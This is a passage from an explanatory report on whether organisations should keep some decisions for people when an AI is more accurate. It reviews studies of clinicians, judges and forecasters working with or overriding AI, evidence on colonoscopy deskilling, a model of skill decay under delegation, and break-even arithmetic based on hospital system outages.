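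The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its answers. The effect size was +0.30 with explanations and feedback, and −0.31 with explanations alone. An explanation probably helps only someone who can find out how often the explained answer is right. But no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. The prostate study showed radiologists their scores between rounds and found no improvement. However, that feedback was a single summary, and by feedback Berger and colleagues mean the right answer after each case.

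### Doctors diagnosing with language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can suggest a diagnosis from a written description of a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. Each physician had an hour to complete up to six cases.

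For each case, physicians gave their three leading diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92%.

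The 16-point gap between assisted physicians and GPT-4 alone does not measure how much accuracy physicians lost by wrongly overriding the model. The researchers had written and refined their instructions to the model, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used such a model once or never. Some physicians may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. The score for the model alone came from only three runs through six cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the researchers did not test any of the possible explanations for the result, such as poor prompting or physicians dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

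Later trials used different training and tools. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan whose participants were all trained to use AI before the researchers divided them into two groups. The 58 who finished had 75 minutes to work through up to six cases. Those with a language model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it (interval 5.5 to 17.5).

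The trained physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where the researchers work. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. An organisation that could recognise such cases in advance could give them to physicians without losing accuracy. But in some of them the physicians will have done better by chance, and cases where physicians do better are much harder to identify in advance than afterwards.

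Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same sort of cases and scoring as the Goh trial but changed the tool. They set up a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and point out where the two disagreed. Physicians pasted the case in, so they no longer had to know what to ask. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who wrote their own answer first scored 75% on that answer and 82% after consulting the AI.

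The AI alone scored 87% in the trial's detailed results (the abstract gives 90%), which was not significantly different from either group's score. The AI's score was based on only 30 answers, so the physicians could still have been several points behind. The gap was much smaller than in the Goh trial, probably because every physician saw a full answer from the AI. Transcripts suggested that the AI drew on what the physician had already written when it was supposed to analyze the case independently, so the physicians who answered first may have received a less useful second opinion.

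The clearest count of errors comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in the field to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first without help. The physicians could then change each answer after seeing the one given by an AI that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

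Chanda and colleagues do not give the AI's own accuracy on the same 736 answers, but it can be calculated from their counts. The physicians first answered 521 correctly and 215 incorrectly. The AI was wrong on 48 of those 521 and right on 171 of those 215, so it was right 521 − 48 + 171 = 644 times, or 87.5%. The assisted physicians were right 608 times, so they made 36 more errors than the AI alone, or 49 per 1,000 questions. Before they saw the AI's answers, they had made 123 more errors than the AI, or 167 per 1,000.

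In the same counts, the physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 cases where the AI was right and with a right answer in 31 cases where the AI was wrong, and the difference is the 36 errors. In most of those 67 cases, the physician began with the wrong answer and kept it.

Citations made the physicians' judgement worse when they seemed to support a wrong answer from the AI. Physicians who had the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer.

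| Study | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Gap between AI alone and assisted physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 16 points |
| Trial in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 11.5 points |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% | 5 or 2 points |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 4.9 points |

The first three rows show marks for the quality of a whole answer, so a gap of 16 points does not mean 160 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. A physician can lose marks for leaving out a piece of evidence and still treat the patient correctly. The AI also had an advantage it would not have in a clinic, because a clinician had already interviewed and examined the patient and written up what mattered. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a physician, partly for this reason.

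Other research on physicians and language models is too mixed to settle the size of the gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled the available studies in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and concluded, on evidence they call highly uncertain, that physicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone. AI can also help more with some medical decisions than with others. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a trial with 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores on decisions about managing patients' care by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

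### Judges and the selective labels problem

In all of these medical experiments, the researchers had a standard to mark every answer against. Courts have no such standard, because a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, and this can be observed only if the defendant is released. The decision therefore determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which is the same selective labels problem as in breast screening.

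Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 140 miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would also release 700, but it would detain 100 people whom the judge released and release 100 whom the judge detained. Of the 100 it would detain, 35 missed court or were arrested again. Some number x of the 100 it would release would have done the same, but nobody knows x because the judge kept those people in jail. The algorithm's total would be 140 − 35 + x, or 105 + x, which is lower than the judge's total only if x is below 35.

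A researcher could estimate x from released defendants with the same criminal record and charges. If 25% of them got into trouble, x would be 25, and the algorithm would appear to do better than the judge by 10. But the judge may have detained those 100 people because of something not in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If the true figure is 45, the judge did better by 10. Estimating x from similar-looking cases therefore tends to favour the algorithm whenever people know something useful that is not in the data.

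Counting only the cases with known outcomes has the opposite fault. It leaves out every defendant whom the judge detained needlessly, so an overcautious judge appears to make few mistakes. The same problem arises with bank lending, because a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.

Researchers can use differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. In many courts, cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 out of 1,000 defendants and 190 of them get into trouble, while a strict judge releases 700 out of 1,000 and 140 get into trouble. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the extra 200 defendants account for the extra 50 cases of trouble, a rate of 25%. A researcher who repeats this among defendants with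 the same risk score can account for whatever the judge saw that the score left out. The estimates are weakest for defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, because the researcher has to extend the trend beyond the data.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events, though the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The difference between the two groups is a serious reason to doubt any single figure for the accuracy gap in a court.

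This study is the best evidence here that having people make real, consequential decisions reduces accuracy, because the judges were doing their ordinary work and the researchers dealt directly with the missing outcomes. However, it measures only missed court dates and new arrests, which is narrower than accuracy in general. Those measures are little help in judging whether detention was fair, which also matters because a judge's decision affects a defendant's liberty.

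### Shop stock and sales forecasts

Companies can avoid the missing-outcomes problem by running experiments. If a merchant keeps a product off the shelf, nobody learns how well it would have sold there, just as nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, worked with a retailer of car replacement parts that used an automated tool. They compared results when merchants could override the tool with results when merchants could not, so the experiment measured what the tool earned on its own.

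The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The losses came from mature and declining products, while overrides increased profit on products whose sales were still growing. This makes sense if the tool learns from past sales, since a new product has few past sales and a merchant may know why customers have started to ask for it. For an old product, the tool has a long record to learn from and the merchant has little to add.

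The 5.77% figure measures money, which is more useful to a business than an error rate because a merchant who makes many cheap mistakes and one very profitable correction could be worth listening to. The 4.9 points lost by the dermatology physicians are in a different unit, so the two figures can't be compared.

Forecasting has the cleanest data, because a company usually finds out how much it sold, regardless of its forecast, unless it ran out of stock. The computer's forecast, the planner's adjusted forecast and the actual sales are on file for the same product and period. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and two colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies whose planners routinely adjusted a computer's forecasts.

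In three of the four companies, adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. A planner who changes a forecast a lot probably has a reason, such as a promotion that the computer doesn't know about, whereas a small change may have no such reason behind it. Planners also did worse when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it, and were more likely to be moving it in the wrong direction, which suggests that they were too optimistic.

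The forecasting study is the main exception among these four fields, and it is the oldest. The computers projected from past sales, while the planners knew about events that could not be inferred from those sales. A modern system with access to the promotion calendar would take away some of that advantage, but it would not stop planners from making small, pointless adjustments, which reduced accuracy even in companies where the planners helped overall.

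### Applying these results to retained cases

The judges, merchants and planners in these studies stepped in because they thought they could improve on the system, not to stay in practice, and could otherwise leave it alone. An organisation that keeps cases for people to decide chooses those cases itself, and it might choose ones where the person has nothing to add and would never have stepped in.

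The size of the loss depends on whether the person sees the AI's output. An assisted person who has no opinion on a case can accept the AI's answer and lose no accuracy relative to it, but an unaided person has to answer anyway. That is why the loss in the hotel-review experiment was 18 points for unaided people and 4 for assisted ones, and why the dermatology physicians' loss fell from 16.7 points to 4.9 when they saw the AI's answer. The loss measured when people override an AI would therefore badly understate the loss from unaided practice.

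The dermatology study and one arm of the Everett trial also suggest a way to get some practice with a smaller loss of accuracy. In both, physicians gave an answer before seeing the AI's, then could revise it. They worked through every case without help, but only the revised answers counted. In the Everett trial, revision closed 7 points of the 12-point gap between the physicians' first answers and the AI alone. This method takes extra time, and physicians who know that a correction is coming may try less hard on the first answer.

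The participants were often unlike the professionals whose skills an organisation would want to maintain. The first meta-analysis included crowdworkers and students alongside doctors, and in the second, crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did. Someone who works with the same system for years, and learns how each case turned out, might be better at judging when to override it than someone who uses it for 30 questions. The judges' results are a reason not to rely on this, since most of them did worse than the algorithm despite their professional experience. But judges rarely learn whether a particular detention was necessary, so their experience may have taught them little.

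Even when there is a loss on average, some people and cases show none. One judge in ten beat the algorithm, the merchants did well with growing products, and most of the planners' companies gained from their adjustments. An organisation that can identify such people or cases may be able to keep some practice going without losing accuracy, though the advantage may disappear when the current system is replaced.

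A plain count of errors can leave out what matters most. For example, the clinician in the invented clinic made more errors than the AI but found more cancers. Vaccaro and colleagues note that rare errors can be extremely harmful in fields such as radiology and bail, and they suggest scoring people and AI by the harm their mistakes can be expected to do. But many of the experiments they pooled used a single measure of overall accuracy.

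## How much skill live decisions preserve

The extra errors from having people decide some cases are justified only if those people later work measurably better unaided than they would have if the AI had decided every case.

Suppose the AI at the invented clinic breaks down after two years, and the clinician, who has been reading 1,000 retained scans a year, gets 8% of scans wrong without it. If a clinician who had read none would also get 8% wrong, the 20 extra errors a year had no benefit. If that clinician would get 12% wrong, the practice prevents 40 errors in every 1,000 scans read while the AI is down. The clinic can measure the 8%, but it can't measure the 12% unless somebody stops practising.

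To measure the value of practice properly, researchers would have to assign clinicians at random to different amounts of unaided work for a year or more and then test everyone without the AI. None of the studies described here did this, so their evidence about how much practice people need is indirect.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the video as the doctor works and draw a box around anything that resembles a growth. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

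Budzyń and colleagues, whose 2025 study found the fall in this rate, studied four Polish centres that were taking part in a trial of AI. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and from then on randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, according to a summary by the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

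The endoscopists' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 16 to 105). A commentary published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling from AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*.

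The claim about skill depends on comparing colonoscopies from the later months with earlier ones, and other things may have changed in between. Randomisation makes the assisted and unaided colonoscopies of the later months comparable with each other, but not with the earlier ones. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether the trial randomised every patient in the later unaided group.

Women made up 62% of the patients before the AI was introduced and 55% after. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate, and adjusting for age and sex makes the fall slightly larger. The adjusted odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been, which would lower a rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%. But the researchers could adjust only for differences between patients that they had recorded.

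Workload is a more serious rival explanation. The doctors also did 734 colonoscopies with AI in the later period, according to a press release on the science news site Scimex. With the 648 unaided ones, that makes 1,382 in three months, 74% more than the 795 in the three months before. If these counts reflect how busy the centres were, the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The study did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Zhou notes that it can greatly affect detection.

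Detection was also disappointing in the AI-assisted colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them (186 of 734), a lower rate than the same centres had without AI a few months earlier. AI normally raises detection, from 36.7% to 44.7% in a pooled analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites. The shortfall in Poland may be chance, but it suggests that something lowered detection in the later months whether or not the AI was on. The cause could have been a loss of skill, rushed examinations or patients with fewer adenomas.

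The Hospitalist reports that detection fell in all four centres, though by very different amounts. If the rates had varied only by chance, all four would have fallen about one time in 16. A busier period could also have lowered detection in every centre, so the shared decline doesn't show that lost skill was the cause.

Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and six cancers before the AI and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change.

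Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work with Budzyń, was surprised by the fall in detection and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI, according to Fortune (2025). If he is right, the study is evidence against relying on retained cases to preserve skill. The doctors still did 47% of their later colonoscopies unaided (648 of 1,382), far more than the one case in ten that the invented clinic keeps for its clinician, and their unaided performance fell anyway. The unaided cases may still have preserved some skill, but no group of doctors used AI every time, so the study can't show whether detection would have fallen further without them.

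### The Norwegian colonoscopy trial

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

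Pedersen and colleagues expected that doctors would find more growths with the AI and keep some of the improvement after losing access to it. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, adenoma or not, so this measure needs no laboratory result. The national registry also already collects it.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
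|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| All doctors | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost it, their detection did not differ significantly from its starting level. The experienced doctors' detection did not change significantly at any point. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that using AI for a period had neither improved nor damaged unaided performance.

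The less experienced doctors appear to have kept more than half of their gain mostly because the share of colonoscopies each doctor did changed. Three of the seven did only 17, 25 and 14 colonoscopies in the final phase. Before the AI, those three had found polyps in 24.7% of their colonoscopies and the other four in 37.5%, so the group's average would have risen even if no doctor's rate had changed. In the final phase, the four who kept up their numbers found polyps in 38.8% of their colonoscopies, and the other three in 17.9% of just 56. In the researchers' statistical model, which compares each doctor with themselves, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI were 1.03 times the odds before.

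The result is also hard to interpret because the less experienced doctors' final-phase colonoscopies took place, on average, 17 months after their first-phase ones. Doctors at that stage of their careers normally improve, so ordinary learning could have offset a loss of skill and left the result flat. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not fall after a hospital adopted AI, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster.

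The experienced doctors had less room to improve with time, so they offer a better test of skill decay. But the AI had not raised their detection. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been reluctant to use it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If they mostly ignored the AI, it was unlikely to erode their skills.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies' margins of error overlap, although their results appear to disagree. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, and the Polish interval runs from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6. A fall of 2 to 5 points would fit both.

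The two studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, where AI makes much of its difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share found to have an adenoma of 5 millimetres or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If doctors who lean on AI get worse mainly at noticing tiny growths, the loss would show up in the Polish results but mostly not in the Norwegian ones. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. A loss confined to tiny growths would also matter less to patients, because few of them become cancers.

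The biggest difference is that the Polish doctors were still switching between assisted and unaided work when researchers measured them, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI. For example, doctors might move their eyes around the screen less when the AI will put a box over anything suspicious, then recover the habit after a few weeks without it. In an earlier laboratory study, doctors' eyes did travel a shorter distance when they watched colonoscopy videos with AI.

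A temporary loss of skill would still matter when doctors have to work without a failed AI. If a hospital's AI failed for a day, its doctors would be in the same state as the Polish ones, whereas doctors at a hospital that withdrew its AI for good would be more like the Norwegian ones, who had months to readjust. The Norwegian trial reports one average for each doctor's whole final phase, which could hide a poor first two weeks.

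### How many cases are enough

Breast screening has the most explicit rules about how much practice a reader needs. American federal rules require a radiologist to have read 960 mammograms in the previous 24 months, an average of 480 a year. Britain's national screening programme requires 5,000 a year. The minimums differ about tenfold between two rich countries with similar technology, which suggests that neither is based on a known point at which skill begins to fail.

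The evidence behind these minimums comes mainly from comparing radiologists who read different numbers of mammograms. *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States* (Buist et al., 2011) studied 120 radiologists. Those who read more mammograms a year raised fewer false alarms and found a similar share of the cancers. This supports asking for more than the American minimum, but radiologists who are good at the work may also choose to do more of it. The comparison doesn't show what happens to the skill of a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year for a decade and then drops to 480, as one might after handing most of the work to an AI.

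The number of cases a reader decides is also a poor guide to how often they practise recognising disease. In a large Swedish trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, standard reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women screened. At that rate, a radiologist reading 480 mammograms a year would find two or three cancers, and one reading 5,000 would find about 25. An organisation that sets aside a random 10% of its screening cases for practice may therefore give its radiologists plenty of normal images to dismiss but hardly any cancers to spot.

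In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, without the usual automated guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours or time since flight school. For an organisation planning retained cases, this suggests that long experience does not make up for a lack of recent practice.

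Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

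The two aviation studies differ on how well handling skills last, perhaps because Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from a precise path. Together they suggest that different skills within a job fade at different speeds. The few takeoffs and landings that American rules require of pilots every 90 days mostly exercise handling, which held up fairly well in the Casner study. A radiologist's work is largely noticing and interpreting, with almost no handling. Those tasks are closer to the ones that gave Casner's pilots trouble, so it would be risky to assume that a few unaided scans every three months would maintain a radiologist's skills.

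### Whether assisted decisions count as practice

The dermatology study found that assisted decisions lose much less accuracy than unaided ones. If agreeing or disagreeing with an AI also maintained people's skills, organisations would have little reason to accept the larger loss from unaided decisions.

A rough check of the Polish figures suggests that lack of practice is a poor explanation for the doctors' decline. Before the AI, the doctors did an average of 42 unaided colonoscopies each in three months, and afterwards they did 34. If assisted colonoscopies gave as much practice as unaided ones, the doctors were getting far more practice than before and should not have become worse. If assisted colonoscopies gave no practice, the doctors had lost only about a fifth of their practice, which seems unlikely to damage skills built over decades so quickly. If the AI did cause the decline, it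 probably did so by changing how doctors looked at the screen, and a few more unaided cases might not fix that.

Evidence from trainees is mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI scored better on quality measures in their later work than doctors who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and evaluated only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily have produced the result. In Norway, the less experienced doctors did not clearly benefit after the AI was gone.

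Doctors using a colonoscopy AI still steer the camera, clean the bowel wall and decide what to remove, so they keep practising most of the job. A language model that writes a diagnosis or a piece of code can take over nearly all of the work. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people who delegated programming tasks to an AI learned the least. People who used the AI but stayed mentally engaged learned more, though less than those who had no AI. The experiment was about learning a skill rather than keeping one, and an expert may lose little by skipping a step that a novice needs to practise. Caosun and Aral also cite a year-long study reporting that cancer specialists' judgement gradually dulled while they used AI support.

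These results suggest that in an assisted decision, people practise only the parts of the work they still do themselves. That favours having them answer before they see the AI's answer, as the dermatology physicians did. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer first mostly practises checking it, which is a useful skill but a different one from reading a scan without one.

### A model of skill under delegation

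Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a mathematical model of a person who does some tasks alone and delegates the rest to an AI. Their model describes the person with two numbers, skill (s) and delegation (p). Skill runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the best possible unaided performance. Delegation is the share of tasks that the person hands to the AI. Skill changes over time like this:

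rate of change of skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D × p × s]

The term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning. It grows with the share of tasks the person does alone and shrinks as their performance nears perfect, because someone who makes few mistakes has few to learn from. The term D × p × s represents decay, which grows with the share of delegated tasks and the person's current skill. D sets how fast decay is compared with learning. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows all changes near either end.

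If the share of delegated tasks stays fixed, skill settles where learning and decay balance:

long-run skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + D × p)

An organisation that sets a quota of retained cases fixes p in this way. The table shows the level at which skill settles for three quotas and three values of D.

| Share of cases the person decides | D = 0.1 | D = 1 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
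| 50% | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

For a clinic that retains 10% of its cases, long-run skill could be 0.53 or 0.05, depending on D. Huang and Vishnoi use D = 2 in their illustrations, but they say the model is meant to show general patterns and is not calibrated to human data. Caosun and Aral assume that people learn and forget at the same rate, so their model gives the same answers as the middle column. In their model, someone who uses AI for half of their work ends up with half of their potential skill.

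Huang and Vishnoi focus mainly on people who choose for themselves how much to delegate. In their model, people delegate more when the AI outperforms them and less when they outperform the AI. Skill can then settle at either of two levels instead of one. The person ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything, and a small difference at the start can decide which.

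Suppose D is 2 and the AI's skill on the same scale is 0.5. A person whose skill is also 0.5 will improve if they start by delegating less than a third of their tasks, and decline if they start with more. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the same person will decline unless they start by delegating less than about 11% of their tasks, and perhaps much less. A better AI makes delegation attractive to more people, and those people practise less.

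This gives an argument for quotas that doesn't depend on the value of D. In the model, a person who delegates freely can lose all their skill, but a fixed quota always preserves some. The argument still depends on people responding to the AI's performance as they do in the model, and the veteran doctors in Norway, who gained nothing from the AI, may not have done so.

How much skill retained cases preserve also depends on other assumptions. In the basic model, a person who delegates everything learns nothing from reading the AI's answers and eventually loses all skill. Huang and Vishnoi also tried a version in which people learn from those answers, and there the person's skill settles above zero. The basic model also treats skill as one number, although Casner's pilots kept some skills and lost others. *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes a third model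 in which complex skills decay faster than simple ones. That is plausible, but it is an assumption, and a radiologist might want evidence for it before agreeing to read more scans than a less specialised colleague.

The model also assumes that practice depends on the share of cases a person decides, while the mammography rules use the number. In the model, a radiologist who decides 10% of 20,000 scans ends up with the same skill as one who decides 10% of 2,000, despite getting ten times as much practice. The Polish doctors did only 18% fewer unaided colonoscopies, but the share they did unaided fell from 100% to 47%. A rule based on numbers would have predicted little change in their skill, while the model predicts a decline. The model also predicts that doctors will regain their skill once they stop delegating, which agrees with the Norwegian result. This agreement is weak evidence for the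 model, because the results would be the same if AI had no effect in either country and the period was busier in Poland.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who uses AI will eventually perform worse than if they had never used it. They assume that anyone who practises alone will in time approach perfect performance and overtake the AI. This assumption makes their model's most pessimistic conclusion a poor guide to the cases discussed here, because organisations face the choice about retained cases when the AI is more accurate than experienced people, many of whom have practised for decades without catching up with it. If people can't overtake the AI, their lost skill matters to the organisation only during fallback.

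An organisation could estimate D for its own staff. Huang and Vishnoi suggest recording which tasks people delegate, occasionally giving them tasks to do alone, and fitting the model to the changes in their performance. They have demonstrated the method only on invented data. It would also need many unaided tasks from each person. The Norwegian doctors did about 100 colonoscopies per phase, and even the pooled results for six of them were too uncertain to tell a loss of 5 percentage points from no loss.

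## Calculating the cost and the break-even point

An organisation can work out how much skill must be preserved by the cases it keeps for people to decide if they are to be worth the errors they cause, even if it doesn't know how fast its staff lose skill. It compares the errors these cases add each year with the errors that staff avoid, because they are in practice, when the AI fails. The break-even point is where the two are equal.

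### The cost of the retained cases

Retained cases cost an organisation the harm from the extra errors, plus staff time:

cost = retained cases × accuracy gap × harm per error + retained cases × staff cost per case

An invented screening service has ten readers and 100,000 scans a year. AI alone gets 5% of scans wrong. Without the AI, a reader in practice gets 7% wrong and a reader out of practice gets 10% wrong. If 500 scans a year, close to the American minimum for mammography, keep a reader at 7%, the ten readers together decide 5,000 scans a year without the AI. Their error rate is 2 points higher than the AI's, so they make 100 more errors than it would have made on those scans. AI alone would make 5,000 errors on all 100,000 scans, so keeping the readers in practice raises the total by 2%.

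If a scan takes five minutes and a reader's time costs $150 an hour, the 5,000 scans also take 417 hours and cost about $62,500. If the average error does $10,000 of harm, the 100 errors cost $1 million and staff time adds about 6%. At $1,000 per error, staff time adds more than 60%. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm also pays higher wages to workers with more skill, whether or not the AI ever fails. The calculations below count only errors, which makes retained cases look somewhat cheaper than they are.

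### The errors that practice avoids during an outage

When the AI is down and everybody knows it, people take over, and those who have kept in practice make fewer errors:

benefit = cases people decide while the AI is down × (unpractised error rate − practised error rate) × harm per error

The invented service receives about 274 scans a day, so a three-day outage leaves its readers with 822 scans. Unpractised readers would get 10% of them wrong and practised readers 7%, so practice avoids about 25 errors during the outage, compared with the 100 extra errors the service has made to keep its readers in practice.

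To avoid 100 errors at 3 points per scan, practised readers would have to decide 3,333 scans while the AI is down, which takes about 12 days. More generally, a service breaks even when

cases decided during outages = retained cases × accuracy gap ÷ skill difference

Here that is 5,000 × 2 ÷ 3. The service makes the 100 extra errors every year, so it must average 12 outage days a year to break even. With one 12-day outage every four years, the average is three days a year, and the maintained skills offset only a quarter of the extra errors.

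This rule can leave out harm per error only if an error does the same harm during an outage as at other times. Hospitals often postpone routine work in a long outage but continue with urgent cases, so an error made then may do more harm. If it did twice as much, the service would break even at six days a year.

### How often clinical systems go down

The best available evidence on outages concerns the record systems and networks that a hospital AI depends on, and most of these outages are short. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals by checking from outside which of their internet services still responded. Among 52 health organisations whose record-system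 connections stopped responding, the median outage lasted 5.1 hours. Of the services timed, 7.8% were down for more than 48 hours. An outage of 5.1 hours would leave the invented service with 58 scans to read without the AI, and keeping its readers in practice would prevent about two errors.

Ordinary faults add up to more downtime. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites a busy emergency department whose record system went down 12 times in 20 months, for a total of 58 hours, or about 35 hours a year. A hospital in Utah averaged about 13 hours a year. *Contingency planning for electronic health record-based care continuity* (Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh, 2014) surveyed large American health systems about the previous three years. According to *EHR failures can be dangerous without having a contingency plan*, 96% of those that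 replied had had an unplanned outage and 70% had had one longer than eight hours.

Long outages mostly come from ransomware, software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, counted 374 attacks on American health care organisations from 2016 to 2021. They found evidence that 166 of these disrupted care, and could establish how long the disruption lasted for 99. The average was 15.8 days, but a minority of very long disruptions pulls it up. Thirty-nine lasted less than a week, 28 lasted one to two weeks and 32 lasted longer. A more recent count by the firm Comparitech, described by Eddy in *Ransomware downtime costs U.S. healthcare organizations $1.9M daily*, gives an average of 17 days.

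In a ransomware attack of average length, 15.8 days, practised readers would avoid about 130 errors, which is more than the invented service's retained cases add in a year. But if one such attack came every ten years, it would add only about 1.6 days to the yearly average. Together with the emergency department's 35 hours of ordinary faults, that makes about three days a year, the length of outage in the example. To reach the break-even point of 12 days a year, ransomware attacks would have to come twice every three years.

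These figures may overstate how many cases people would decide without the AI, because an attack that disables the AI may also stop the scans. After malware shut down the record system of the American hospital group AnMed on July 26, the group closed more than 80 physician offices and imaging facilities for several days, according to HFMA's *Healthcare Finance Technology*. Shorter outages may not disturb care. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the American health department, found that over half of hospitals had experienced an unplanned disruption to their record systems, and that this delayed care at only about a quarter of them.

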